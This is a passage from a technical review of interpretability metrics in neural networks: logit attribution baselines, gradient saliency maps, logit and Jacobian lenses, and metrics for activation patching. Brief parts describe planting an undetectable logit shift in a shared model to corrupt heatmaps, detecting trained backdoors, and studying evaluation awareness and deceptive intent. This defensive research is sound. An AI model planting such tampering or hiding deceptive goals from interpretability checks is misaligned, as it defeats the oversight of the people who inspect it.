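| Baseline | Credit for A | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | What did the head add to A's logit in this set of weights? |
| Average of all tokens | 0 | Did A gain more than the average token? |
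| Token B | −1 | Did the head favour A over B? |
| Token C | +1 | Did the head favour A over C? |
| All tokens, when the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 | −0.84 | Did A become more likely? |
| All tokens, when they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | +0.41 | Did A become more likely? |

The last two rows give the change in the logarithm of A's probability. In the first of them it is

$$2 - \log(0.1e^2 + 0.8e^3 + 0.1e^1) = 2 - 2.84 = -0.84$$

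so A falls from 10% to 4.3%. The head gives B a bigger boost than A, and B already has most of the probability. In the last row C has most of the probability and gains least from the head, so A rises from 10% to 15%.

All six numbers are correct, but shift invariance undermines only the first. In a twin network with the same output probabilities, the head could add −3, −2 and −4 instead. The head's raw credit for A would then be −3, but every other row of the table would stay the same.

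In the example, a centered credit of zero, as in the second row, can come from a head that lowers A's probability by more than half or from one that raises it by half. This contradicts the claim Chen and colleagues make in a footnote that centering makes a component's credit measure how much it raises the target's probability. Centering subtracts an average that weights every token equally, but the change in log-probability depends on how probable each token is. Centered credit and the change in log-probability agree only when the changes are small and the model gives all tokens the same probability.

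*DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for attributing a model's outputs, uses an average that does track probability. From A's logit change it subtracts a weighted average of all the logit changes. Each token's weight is proportional to the logarithmic mean of its probabilities before and after,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{\log p_{\text{after}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}$$

In the fifth row, the weights for A, B and C are 0.07, 0.88 and 0.05. The weighted average is 2.84, which gives exactly −0.84.

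One drawback of log-probability is that the credit each component gets depends on the order in which the components are counted. Suppose A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and two identical heads each add 2, 3 and 1 to their logits. The first head counted lowers A's log-probability by 0.84 and the second lowers it by 0.96, whereas both heads get the same logit credit.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives another reason for staying with logits: gradients through the softmax vanish when the model is confident. At a probability of 0.99, a small increase in a token's logit raises its probability by only about a hundredth as much. This supports measuring before the softmax, but it doesn't favor a single logit over a difference between two logits, which is also measured there. Attribution to a single logit also misses any component that raises a token's probability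 only by lowering the logits of other tokens. Suppose tokens A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and a head subtracts 5 from B's logit and leaves the other two unchanged. The head's attribution to A's logit is zero, even though it raises A's probability from 10% to 49%.

### Gradients of a logit

Researchers also assign credit to the input, especially with image classifiers. They compute how much a logit would change if one pixel changed slightly. These rates of change make up the logit's gradient, and a map of them is supposed to show which pixels matter.

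Srinivas and Fleuret prove in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that such a map can have any content at all. Let $f_i(x)$ be the logit of class $i$ for an image $x$, and let $g(x)$ be any function of the image that has a gradient. Adding $g$ to every logit gives

$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

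The loss when $i$ is the correct class is $-f_i + \log \sum_j \exp(f_j)$, and its gradient is

$$-\nabla f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes the loss gradient by $-\nabla g + \sum_j p_j \nabla g$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. So the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient stay the same, while the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$. For example, if $m$ is a picture of a teapot and $g(x) = m \cdot x$, the teapot is added to the gradient map of every class, but the classifier labels every image as before.

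The loss gradient avoids this problem because it compares the class with the probability-weighted average of all classes. But Srinivas and Fleuret point out that it is close to zero on confident predictions. A tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can also change the gradient a great deal while barely changing the loss.

### Why real gradients look sensible

In practice, the logit gradients of ordinary classifiers often do outline the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation based on reading $\exp(f_i(x))$ as proportional to the joint probability of image and label, the same reading that joint energy-based models train for. If all classes are equally common, it follows that

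$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y = i)$$

The gradient would then show which pixel changes make the image more typical of class $i$. They hypothesize that ordinary training happens to bring this implicit density close to the real distribution of images, and that this is why gradient maps look sensible.

To test it, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which trains the gradients to follow the density of the data, and another used a reversed objective meant to spoil the match. A third penalised large gradients. To judge each version's implicit density, they started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise one class's logit, and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised the class.

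| Version | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then tested the gradient maps by replacing the pixels each map ranked least important with the image's average value. Accuracy should drop less with a better map. The score-matched and gradient-penalised versions had the best maps and the reversed version had the worst, as the hypothesis predicts.

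In these results, a better implicit density goes with better maps, but the cause is unclear. The gradient penalty did better than score matching even though it doesn't train on density, so smoothness could account for both improvements. The ordinary network also assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, which counts against the idea that ordinary training learns the density of real images. The authors say they can't explain why ordinary training would learn it.

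If the hypothesis is right, a gradient map may show what a class looks like rather than how the network tells classes apart. A cat-dog classifier's "cat" gradient could highlight fur because cats have fur, although fur doesn't help to tell a cat from a dog. One experiment supports this by applying maps from all four versions of the network to the ordinary one. The score-matched and gradient-penalised maps explained the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. A map that works better when it comes from a different network probably tells us more about the images than about this network's decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. They also recommend that pixel-removal tests record changes in probability or accuracy, since a change in a logit has the same free constant.

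### A heatmap in the wrong corner

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the proof's result using Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from the activations of a late layer of an image classifier and the gradient of a class score with respect to those activations. They took VGG19, a standard network trained to recognise everyday objects, and summed the activations in the top-left position of its last pooling layer. They then multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit.

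This extra amount differs from image to image but is the same for every class, so the altered network gives the same probabilities as the original. The heatmaps computed from logits moved to the upper-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Those computed from probabilities stayed on the ball, the lines in the grass and the dog.

Further training would not remove the alteration, because the loss doesn't depend on the added amount and so produces no gradient to correct it. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could plant such a change in a shared model to undermine confidence in it, and that the change would be hard to notice. They also think something similar might arise by accident. Their examples don't show how often that happens, because the shift in them was large and built by hand. But brightness can shift a robust classifier's logits, which suggests that smaller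 shifts of this kind do occur naturally.

Attribution methods that multiply a gradient by the input also need a baseline for the input. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two classifiers of handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their weights were identical except for an adjustment in the first layer that made their predictions the same. If the gradient at a black pixel is 2, gradient times input gives that pixel a credit of 0 in the first network and −2 in the second.

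Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, had the same problem when the reference was all zeros. Using a black image in each network's own encoding fixed it. However, that reference also failed when the inputs were shifted by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. Anyone using a reference therefore has to specify which changes to the input it protects against.

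### Subtracting the average token

For language models, the usual repair is to center the target. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs of the kind now in common use, which trace how a model arrives at a particular token. They replace the MLP layers with a substitute built from more interpretable features, and hold the attention patterns and rescaling fixed, so that each feature's direct effect on the next is linear. The graph ends at an output token. In Hanna and Ameisen's account of the algorithm, the target there is the token's unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector. Chen and colleagues start from the same target. Leaving the rescaling aside, component $k$'s credit for token $A$ is

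$$c_k \cdot (w_A - \bar w)$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of all the unembedding vectors. In the twin networks described earlier, the vector added to every unembedding appears in both $w_A$ and $\bar w$ and cancels, so each component gets the same credit in both networks. All the credits add up to A's centered logit, which outsiders can recover from log-probabilities, as Finlayson and colleagues showed.

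This solves the problem of the free constant, but it doesn't make the average token a natural point of comparison. Suppose we add a fourth token, D, to the three-token example, with a logit so low that the model never produces it, and the head lowers D's logit by 6. The average change is now (2 + 3 + 1 − 6)/4, or 0, so the head's centered credit for A rises from 0 to 2, even though the model writes the same text as before. Real vocabularies have around 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant at any given position, and each counts as much in the average as the second most likely token.

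Centering can also give a large credit to a component that doesn't affect the choice being studied. If a feature adds 3 to the logits of both "a" and "an" and nothing to any other token, its centered credit for "an" is almost exactly 3, but it doesn't favour "an" over "a". When the two articles already have 99% of the probability between them, the feature raises the log-probability of "an" by only about 0.01. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that much of the influence in their own graphs flows through features like this, which indicate that an article is due without favouring either one. They tested the planning features by switching them off or amplifying them, rather than relying on those features' share of the graph.

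### Why A and not B

When there is an obvious rival token, one can use it as the baseline. The target becomes $w_A - w_B$, and a component's credit is what it adds to the logit difference between the two tokens. Chen and colleagues note that this makes centering unnecessary, because the constant cancels. The credits still add up across components, but they apply only to that pair of tokens. The head in the example scores −1 against B and +1 against C.

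Chen and colleagues use this kind of target on the prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Alice". Their method, which traces credit back to the words of the prompt, gives the second "Bob" +7.3% of the total positive credit for predicting "Bob" over "Alice". One might have expected negative credit, because earlier research on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, had found heads that read the second "Bob" and suppress that name at the end.

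The positive sign is misleading because a name in the prompt also promotes itself through copying. In matched prompts where no name repeats, a name in the same position gets 23.9% credit for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. The 7.3% is close to the 8.7%, as one would expect if suppression had cancelled all of the copying. Contrasting "Bob" with "Alice" removed the free constant, but interpreting the sign also required a second baseline, a prompt without the repetition.

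In the same comparison, first-layer components ranked high both with and without the repeated name, much like a constant added to every prompt. For components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier experiments had tied to the task, the share of cases in which they appeared on the relevant path fell by 30 to 70 percentage points without the repetition. High credit on one prompt doesn't distinguish the two groups. Chen and colleagues also warn that a component can contribute without being causally necessary, and that their diagnosis requires a matched prompt.

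### The logit lens

Direct attribution multiplies one component's output by the unembedding vectors. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this to the whole running state partway through the network. If $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix of all the unembedding vectors, the lens computes

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

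where norm is the model's final rescaling. At the last layer this is the model's real output. At earlier layers, *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as what the model would choose if it had to commit to a prediction at that point.

*Agentic Large Language Models* goes further and calls the result the model's current belief. The calculation doesn't justify that, because softmax and a ranking produce a top token from any list of numbers, including one that has nothing to do with the vocabulary. Logits of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 produce a top token even though the probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. A chart covering 60 layers and 10 positions has 600 top tokens, so a reader looking for something suggestive will probably find it.

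*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers, the top tokens from the logit lens came mostly from outside the 1,000 most frequent. The paper's explanation is that tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top 1,000, so most arbitrary choices would too. Without that explanation, the result could mislead readers into concluding that models start with rare words and move towards common ones.

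The top token from the logit lens is not enough to support a claim about the model, for two reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, points out that the lens assumes the intermediate state is already in the format the output layer expects, and that it doesn't test what role the decoded token plays in the computation. Better lenses address the first problem.

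### Corrected lenses

The tuned lens learns an adjustment for each layer so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. Using this lens, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that frequent tokens ranked highest in early layers, the opposite of the logit lens result. To check that the lens hadn't just learned to favour frequent tokens, the researchers changed how often they updated it on those tokens during training, and the pattern remained.

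The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it also tends to skip ahead to the answer when the model is still on an intermediate step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens as an alternative for this reason, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

The Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ changes the final state, at the same position and later ones. Averaging this over many ordinary texts gives a single matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer, and the lens decodes

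$$\text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the state unchanged. Like the logit lens, the new lens always produces a top token. It is causal in that $J_\ell$ comes from the effects of changes, but those effects are averaged over other texts.

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model, by using lenses to decode the difference between a suspect model's weights and those of the original. Within individual layers, the Jacobian lens usually ranked words naming the backdoor higher than the logit lens did. When they combined the layers, it rarely ranked them higher, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, filters out noisy parts of the average and gives more weight to the parts that recover known intermediate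 steps. It put a word naming the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

### Controls that make a reading evidence

The second gap calls for comparisons, and the right comparison depends on what else could have put the token at the top. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless model on the same prompts but with normal answers. Comparing the models showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, the method ranked the backdoor's secret trigger near the top, but ranked it just as high in the harmless model. The method had found a phrase that appeared in both models' training data, whether or not it triggered a backdoor.

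A token can also rank first in one text because it ranks first in every text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave large language models questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", followed by a row of dots or other filler, and asked for the answer with no written reasoning. To correct for tokens that are always probable, they took each token's logit lens probability at each layer and dot and subtracted its mean across all the questions. A line break with a probability of 0.30 in every case would score zero, while "35" at 0.04 against a mean of 0.001 would score 0.039.

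On questions of this type, the hidden number was among the top two numeric tokens in 84.8% of the cases that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. Some number always comes first when only numbers are ranked, so this figure needs a baseline, and with shuffled tokens the success rate was about 1%. The choice of lens mattered little on a harder task with two hidden numbers, where a Jacobian lens gave results within two percentage points of the logit lens.

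Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used these values by copying its stored internal values at the dots from one question into a run on another. In the second run, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th, and became the output 13% of the time. In the task with two hidden numbers, copying only the 12 positions where the lens had found the first number produced 93% of the effect of copying every position, while copying the other 41 had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than the decoded tokens alone, because the lens had identified in advance which positions should matter.

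Comparing conditions takes less work. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why models sometimes produce a word after being told not to. It tracked the word's logit lens probability through 28 layers, with and without the instruction. Without the instruction, the curves were nearly identical for the prompts where the model would later obey it and those where it would fail. With the instruction, the curves separated in the last few layers, as the probability fell when the model obeyed and kept rising when it failed. The difference between the curves is informative even if the lens is somewhat inaccurate, as long as it is inaccurate in the same way in both conditions.

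Choosing the words and layers beforehand also makes wishful interpretation less likely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a Jacobian lens to test whether words about evaluation could predict a model's behaviour when it was being tested. It took one evaluation word list and the range of layers from earlier work, and added a control list, so its own results couldn't influence the choice of layers.

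### When the expected token is missing

A missing token is harder to interpret than a present one. In one experiment in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the lens found no words about fish or poison in a vector taken from neutral conditions. As a positive control, the researchers applied the lens to a vector that had to contain information about the task. Ten such words appeared among the top 100, which showed that the lens could find them when the information was there.

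Without such a check, a lens's failure to find an answer can easily be mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't have one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens to judge whether a model had internally settled on an answer at each step of its written reasoning. It compared the lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal state into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words. At middle layers the two agreed on 75.6% of 8,864 steps. In the other 24.4%, Patchscopes found the answer and the lens didn't, so the paper rightly concludes that its figures for how often the model had settled on the answer are lower bounds. But it also says that Patchscopes validates any unfaithfulness the lens detects, which these disagreements contradict.

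Some internal states may have no suitable token. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when a researcher adds them to its state, can work even when the logit lens can't decode them. Brauer and colleagues warn more generally that their readout can't detect anything stored in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, or computed in the attention patterns, and that changing the lens wouldn't help. Their tasks had intermediate values with obvious names, such as a number or a city. They expect a goal or an intention to deceive to be harder to read, since no single token may correspond to it.

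## Logit differences and probabilities in activation patching

Direct attribution measures only what a component itself adds to the logits. To include its effects through later layers, researchers change the component's output while the model runs and observe how the answer changes. The usual method is activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Each component's score depends heavily on how the researcher measures the change in the answer.

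### One experiment, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The experiment takes three runs of the model.

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and store the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right ending is now "John".
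3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the one stored in the first run.

If the third run's output moves back towards "Mary", the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda repeated this for every head, averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

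Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for it. If the answer requires both components A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but breaking A alone ruins the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but breaking A alone does nothing.

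### What each metric misses

There are five common ways to score the patched run:

- the logit of "Mary"
- the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's
- the log-probability of "Mary"
- the probability of "Mary"
- accuracy, meaning whether "Mary" ranks first

In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03. The correct name averaged 0.48 on clean prompts, so "John" should have about the same probability on corrupted prompts. The table starts from these values and applies four invented patches.

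| Patch | Mary | John | Change in logit difference | Change in Mary's log-probability | Change in John's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 48.0% | | | |
| Raises Mary's logit by 2 | 18.6% | 40.3% | +2.00 | +1.82 | −0.18 |
| Lowers John's logit by 2 | 5.1% | 11.1% | +2.00 | +0.54 | −1.46 |
| Raises both logits by 2 | 5.2% | 83.3% | 0 | +0.55 | +0.55 |
| Damages the model | 0.1% | 0.2% | +2.08 | −3.40 | −5.48 |

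The logit difference increases by the same amount whether Mary's logit rises or John's falls by that amount, and it doesn't change when a patch raises both equally. Zhang and Nanda consider the second property an advantage. A head that promotes all names does something useful, but it doesn't help the model choose between these two.

The last row is more worrying, because the damaged model gets the highest score even though it has almost stopped predicting either name. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can easily happen, because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. Any patch that pushes the model towards random guessing then reduces the wrong answer's probability more than the right answer's.

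Mary's probability and log-probability fall in that row, but they are nearly the same for the patch that lowers John and the patch that raises both names. Accuracy is zero in every row because "John" always ranks above "Mary". When many components each contribute a little, accuracy may give all the credit to whichever one happens to push the answer into first place.

The raw logit includes the arbitrary constant discussed earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" for this reason, though they say it tends to work in practice. With four answer options, one can remove the constant by centering the logits over those options, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does. Centering also captures the effect of components that help by lowering the logits of the wrong options.

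### Why the starting point matters

Suppose a patch adds 2 to one token's logit and leaves all the others unchanged. The effect on that token's probability depends on its probability before the patch.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | +0.6 | +1.99 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | +38 | +0.57 | +2 |
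| 0.99 | 0.9986 | +0.9 | +0.009 | +2 |

Probability compresses effects at both ends of its range, and log-probability only at the top, so both can hide very large changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forbidden Facts* that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 logits. The probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by 0.01, but 9.22 logits is a big difference inside the network and may take several components to produce.

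Log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, avoid the compression. For a token $i$ in a softmax,

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = l_i - \log\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(l_j)$$

A token's log-odds are a logit difference whose baseline is all the other tokens pooled together. The arbitrary constant shared by all the logits cancels, and adding $c$ to the token's logit raises its log-odds by exactly $c$ from any starting point. Likely tokens have more weight in the pool than unlikely ones, so the thousands of irrelevant tokens that can distort a centered logit have almost no influence on the log-odds.

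The choice of scale can change which components look most important. In one experiment in *Forbidden Facts*, Llama 2 had to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" under an instruction not to say "floor". It answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. When the researchers told the model it was an assistant "from California", the probability fell to 17.7%, because heads that suppress forbidden words reacted to the extra mention. Patching the top suppressing head raised it to 37.3%, and patching the top three raised it to 59.9%. In percentage points, the first head adds 19.6 and the next two together add 22.6. In log-odds, the first head adds 1.02 and the next two together add 0.92, so the order reverses.

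### Log-odds as a measure of evidence

A change in log-odds also has an interpretation in terms of evidence. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of $p$ and then hears a piece of news. The news had probability $a$ if the event is true and $b$ if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the new log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{a}{b}$$

The second term, the log Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence regardless of what the person believed before. A patch that adds 2 to the log-odds of "Mary" multiplies the odds by about 7.4, the same effect as evidence that is 7.4 times as likely if the answer is "Mary" as if it isn't.

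This score measures only the size of the effect. A head that promoted "Mary" in every sentence could get the same score, although it would contain no evidence about who received the book.

Log Bayes factors from independent pieces of evidence add up, and Wang and colleagues checked whether those from different components do too. They replaced components one at a time and added the effects, then replaced the same components together. The joint effect was larger than the sum, even though they held every other component's output fixed. The two were close when only a few components were replaced, especially in the larger models. So a log Bayes factor is a reasonable effect size for one component, but the sum over many components only approximates their joint effect.

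Log-odds, like log-probability, can rise by nearly the same amount for different reasons. In the table of invented patches, lowering John's logit raises Mary's log-odds by 0.56, and raising both names' logits raises them by 0.57. Distinguishing these patches requires a comparison with John.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda used an existing claim about where models store facts to test how much the choice of metric matters. Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the middle MLP layers retrieve a fact while processing the last token of its subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five neighbouring layers at a time, at every token position.

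They corrupted the prompts by either swapping in the other subject or adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues had done. The table shows the total effect at the last subject token divided by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

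The last token has by far the largest effect when measured by probability, but when measured by logit difference, its effect is only slightly ahead with swapped subjects and behind with noise. The ratio between effects also varies considerably with the kind of corruption.

The compression at low probabilities can explain a gap of this kind. On the clean prompts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% and a logit 6.85 above that of the other subject's answer. For a pair with exactly these values, "Paris" starts at about 0.05% in the corrupted run, where the roles are reversed. A patch that adds 3 to its logit raises its probability by 1 percentage point, while a patch that adds 6 raises it by 17. The second patch has twice the effect of the first in logits but almost 18 times the effect in probability, so measuring in probability attributes nearly all of the effect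 to the strongest position.

The probability figures show how close each position comes to producing "Paris" by itself. They are a poor guide to how much each position contributes to the total effect, which was the question at issue.

### Heads that work against the answer

Probability can also miss a component. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who first traced how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, found two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number), that lower the correct name's score. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name, logit difference detected both heads, but probability missed 11.10.

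"Mary" had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The detection threshold was a fall of 0.027, nearly all of that probability. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the threshold. When the prompt was corrupted with noise instead of a swapped name, "Mary" started at 0.13, and the probability metric detected both heads.

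Zhang and Nanda then replaced all three names with unrelated ones, which left the original answer with a probability of 0.0005. They could no longer detect either head using probability, but they still could using logit difference. Probability cannot fall below zero, so patching could lower it by at most 0.0005. Log-probability has no such floor, and it drops by 2.3 when probability falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005.

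Dividing the change by the starting probability isn't a good fix. In an arithmetic task with GPT-J, such a metric produced extremely sharp peaks. Zhang and Nanda traced these to the tiny probability in the denominator, which magnified every gap between layers.

### The case for probabilities

On these results, Zhang and Nanda advise against probability as a metric. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, agree that logits can reveal components that demote an answer, but they report probabilities as well. Studying how Llama, Olmo and Qwen models answer multiple-choice questions, they give three reasons:

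- Probabilities show how a token stands against the whole vocabulary, which affects what the model writes.
- They allow comparison between models whose logits have different scales.
- They separate a change specific to the answer tokens from one that affects every token.

The second and third reasons are good objections to raw logits but not to logit differences, which have the same meaning in every model and cancel any change that affects all tokens equally. The first reason does apply to logit differences, because the logit for "Mary" could be 5 higher than the logit for "John" while both tokens have almost no chance of appearing.

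*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit differences for tasks with a single right token and a single wrong one, and probability differences for other tasks.

### Whether the advice has held up

Logit difference is still the usual recommendation for choices between two tokens. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) prefers it because removing a component can shift probability to unrelated tokens, which adds noise to probability differences.

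Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, also chose logits after comparing several metrics. They studied whether four models expect a living agent after phrases like "The bridge was inspected by the" and a non-living cause after "The bridge was flooded by the". No single word is the correct completion, so they subtracted the average logit of over 400 inanimate nouns from that of over 400 nouns for people.

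Like a centered logit, this average gives unlikely words as much weight as likely ones. Zero may also be the wrong threshold. If a model gives nouns for people higher logits in every sentence, the average difference can be positive even after "flooded by the". Subtracting one sentence's score from the other's removes this bias. But Punzo and colleagues also required the first score to be positive and the second negative, and only 45% to 50% of the pairs passed. Some of the failures may come from the choice of nouns rather than the models.

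Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the patched run's entire output distribution with the clean run's. It registers changes in tokens the researcher didn't think to track, but it doesn't show which answer gained. Rounding can also distort it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that the divergence became infinite in Pythia-160M when rounding turned tiny probabilities into zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) scored 32,477 connections in GPT-2 small on the two-names task, and at ordinary 32-bit precision, 19.3% of the scores were negative or more than 10% off. The 1,000 highest-ranked connections were still the right ones, so the errors mattered mainly for the small scores.

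The strongest evidence that metrics matter comes from *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which analysed the two-names task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings. Of the pairs of combinations that gave a result, 73.2% led to different statements about how the model does the task. Fixing the evaluation metric cut this to 59.4%, while fixing any other single setting cut it by about three percentage points at most. Part of the metric's influence may come from a filter that discarded 0.3% of results under one metric and 77.9% under another. The study supports Zhang and Nanda's warning about sensitivity, but it doesn't show that logit difference is the right choice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes that no single combination of method and metric recovers all the known heads for this task.

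### Which metrics to report together

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating many metrics, since each takes little compute once the model has run. They trust logit difference over the other metrics when the results disagree, but also advise checking the log-probabilities of the individual answers.

For a single prompt, the two log-probabilities before and after the patch are enough to calculate every other number in the table below except KL divergence. Average log-probabilities over several prompts are not enough, because the average probability can't be calculated from them.

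| Reported | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Logit difference alone | The patch changed the balance between the two answers. |
| Logit difference and both log-probabilities | One answer gained or the other lost, relative to the rest of the vocabulary. |
| Logit difference and the two answers' combined probability | The model is still choosing between these answers, or has stopped doing so. |
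| Log-odds and the probabilities before and after | The component has an effect of this size, which does or doesn't change what the model is likely to write. |
| Logit difference and KL divergence | The patch restored the clean run's output generally, or only the balance between the two answers. |

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) set a minimum for the combined probability. They gave Gemma and Qwen models instructions such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and counted a patch as reversing the answer only if "dog" and "cat" together kept a probability of at least 30%. Under this rule, patching in a random vector reversed the answer only about 2% of the time. The damaged model in the earlier table would fail the test, with a combined probability of 0.3%. The patch that only lowers John would also fail, with 16%, although its effect on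 John is real. The rule is therefore better suited to claims that the model switched answers than to claims about what a component contributes.

Even a clean reversal of the logit difference doesn't show that the model normally chooses its answer this way. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies interventions that change the sign of this difference through later computation that doesn't occur in ordinary runs with the same output. Using another output metric can't rule this out, but testing a new case sometimes can. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a small set of directions in the model's internal state to swap "dog" and "cat", and the swap succeeded on every held-out example. The same directions worked at most 1.3% of the time on "fox" and "owl", so they encoded something specific to the original pair rather than a general step for choosing the answer.

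## Percentage scores for circuits and learned features

Activation patching usually scores one component at a time. To judge a whole explanation, researchers often report the percentage of a model's behaviour that it recovers. The explanation may be a circuit, meaning a small set of components and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour, or it may be a set of learned features. The usual formula compares the explanation's score with those of the full model and an ablated one:

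$$\text{recovered} = \frac{m_{\text{explanation}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $m$ is any measure of the behaviour, often a logit difference. Adding a constant to $m$, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the percentage unchanged, so the formula removes arbitrary zero points and units. In exchange, the result depends on the ablated score. As in the earlier example, a circuit that scores 3 when the full model scores 4 recovers 50% if the ablated model scores 2. If the ablated model scores −6, the same circuit recovers 90%. It falls short of the full model by 1 in both cases, as a rearranged formula makes clear:

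$$\text{recovered} = 1 - \frac{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{explanation}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}$$

The more damage the ablation does, the smaller the shortfall looks. The percentage can also exceed 100% or fall below zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports negative values instead of rounding them up to zero, because a negative value means that an intervention did worse than the baseline.

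### Loss recovered

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. To test one, researchers put the rewritten state back into the model and measure the loss on ordinary text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the standard definition of "loss recovered". An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same baseline.

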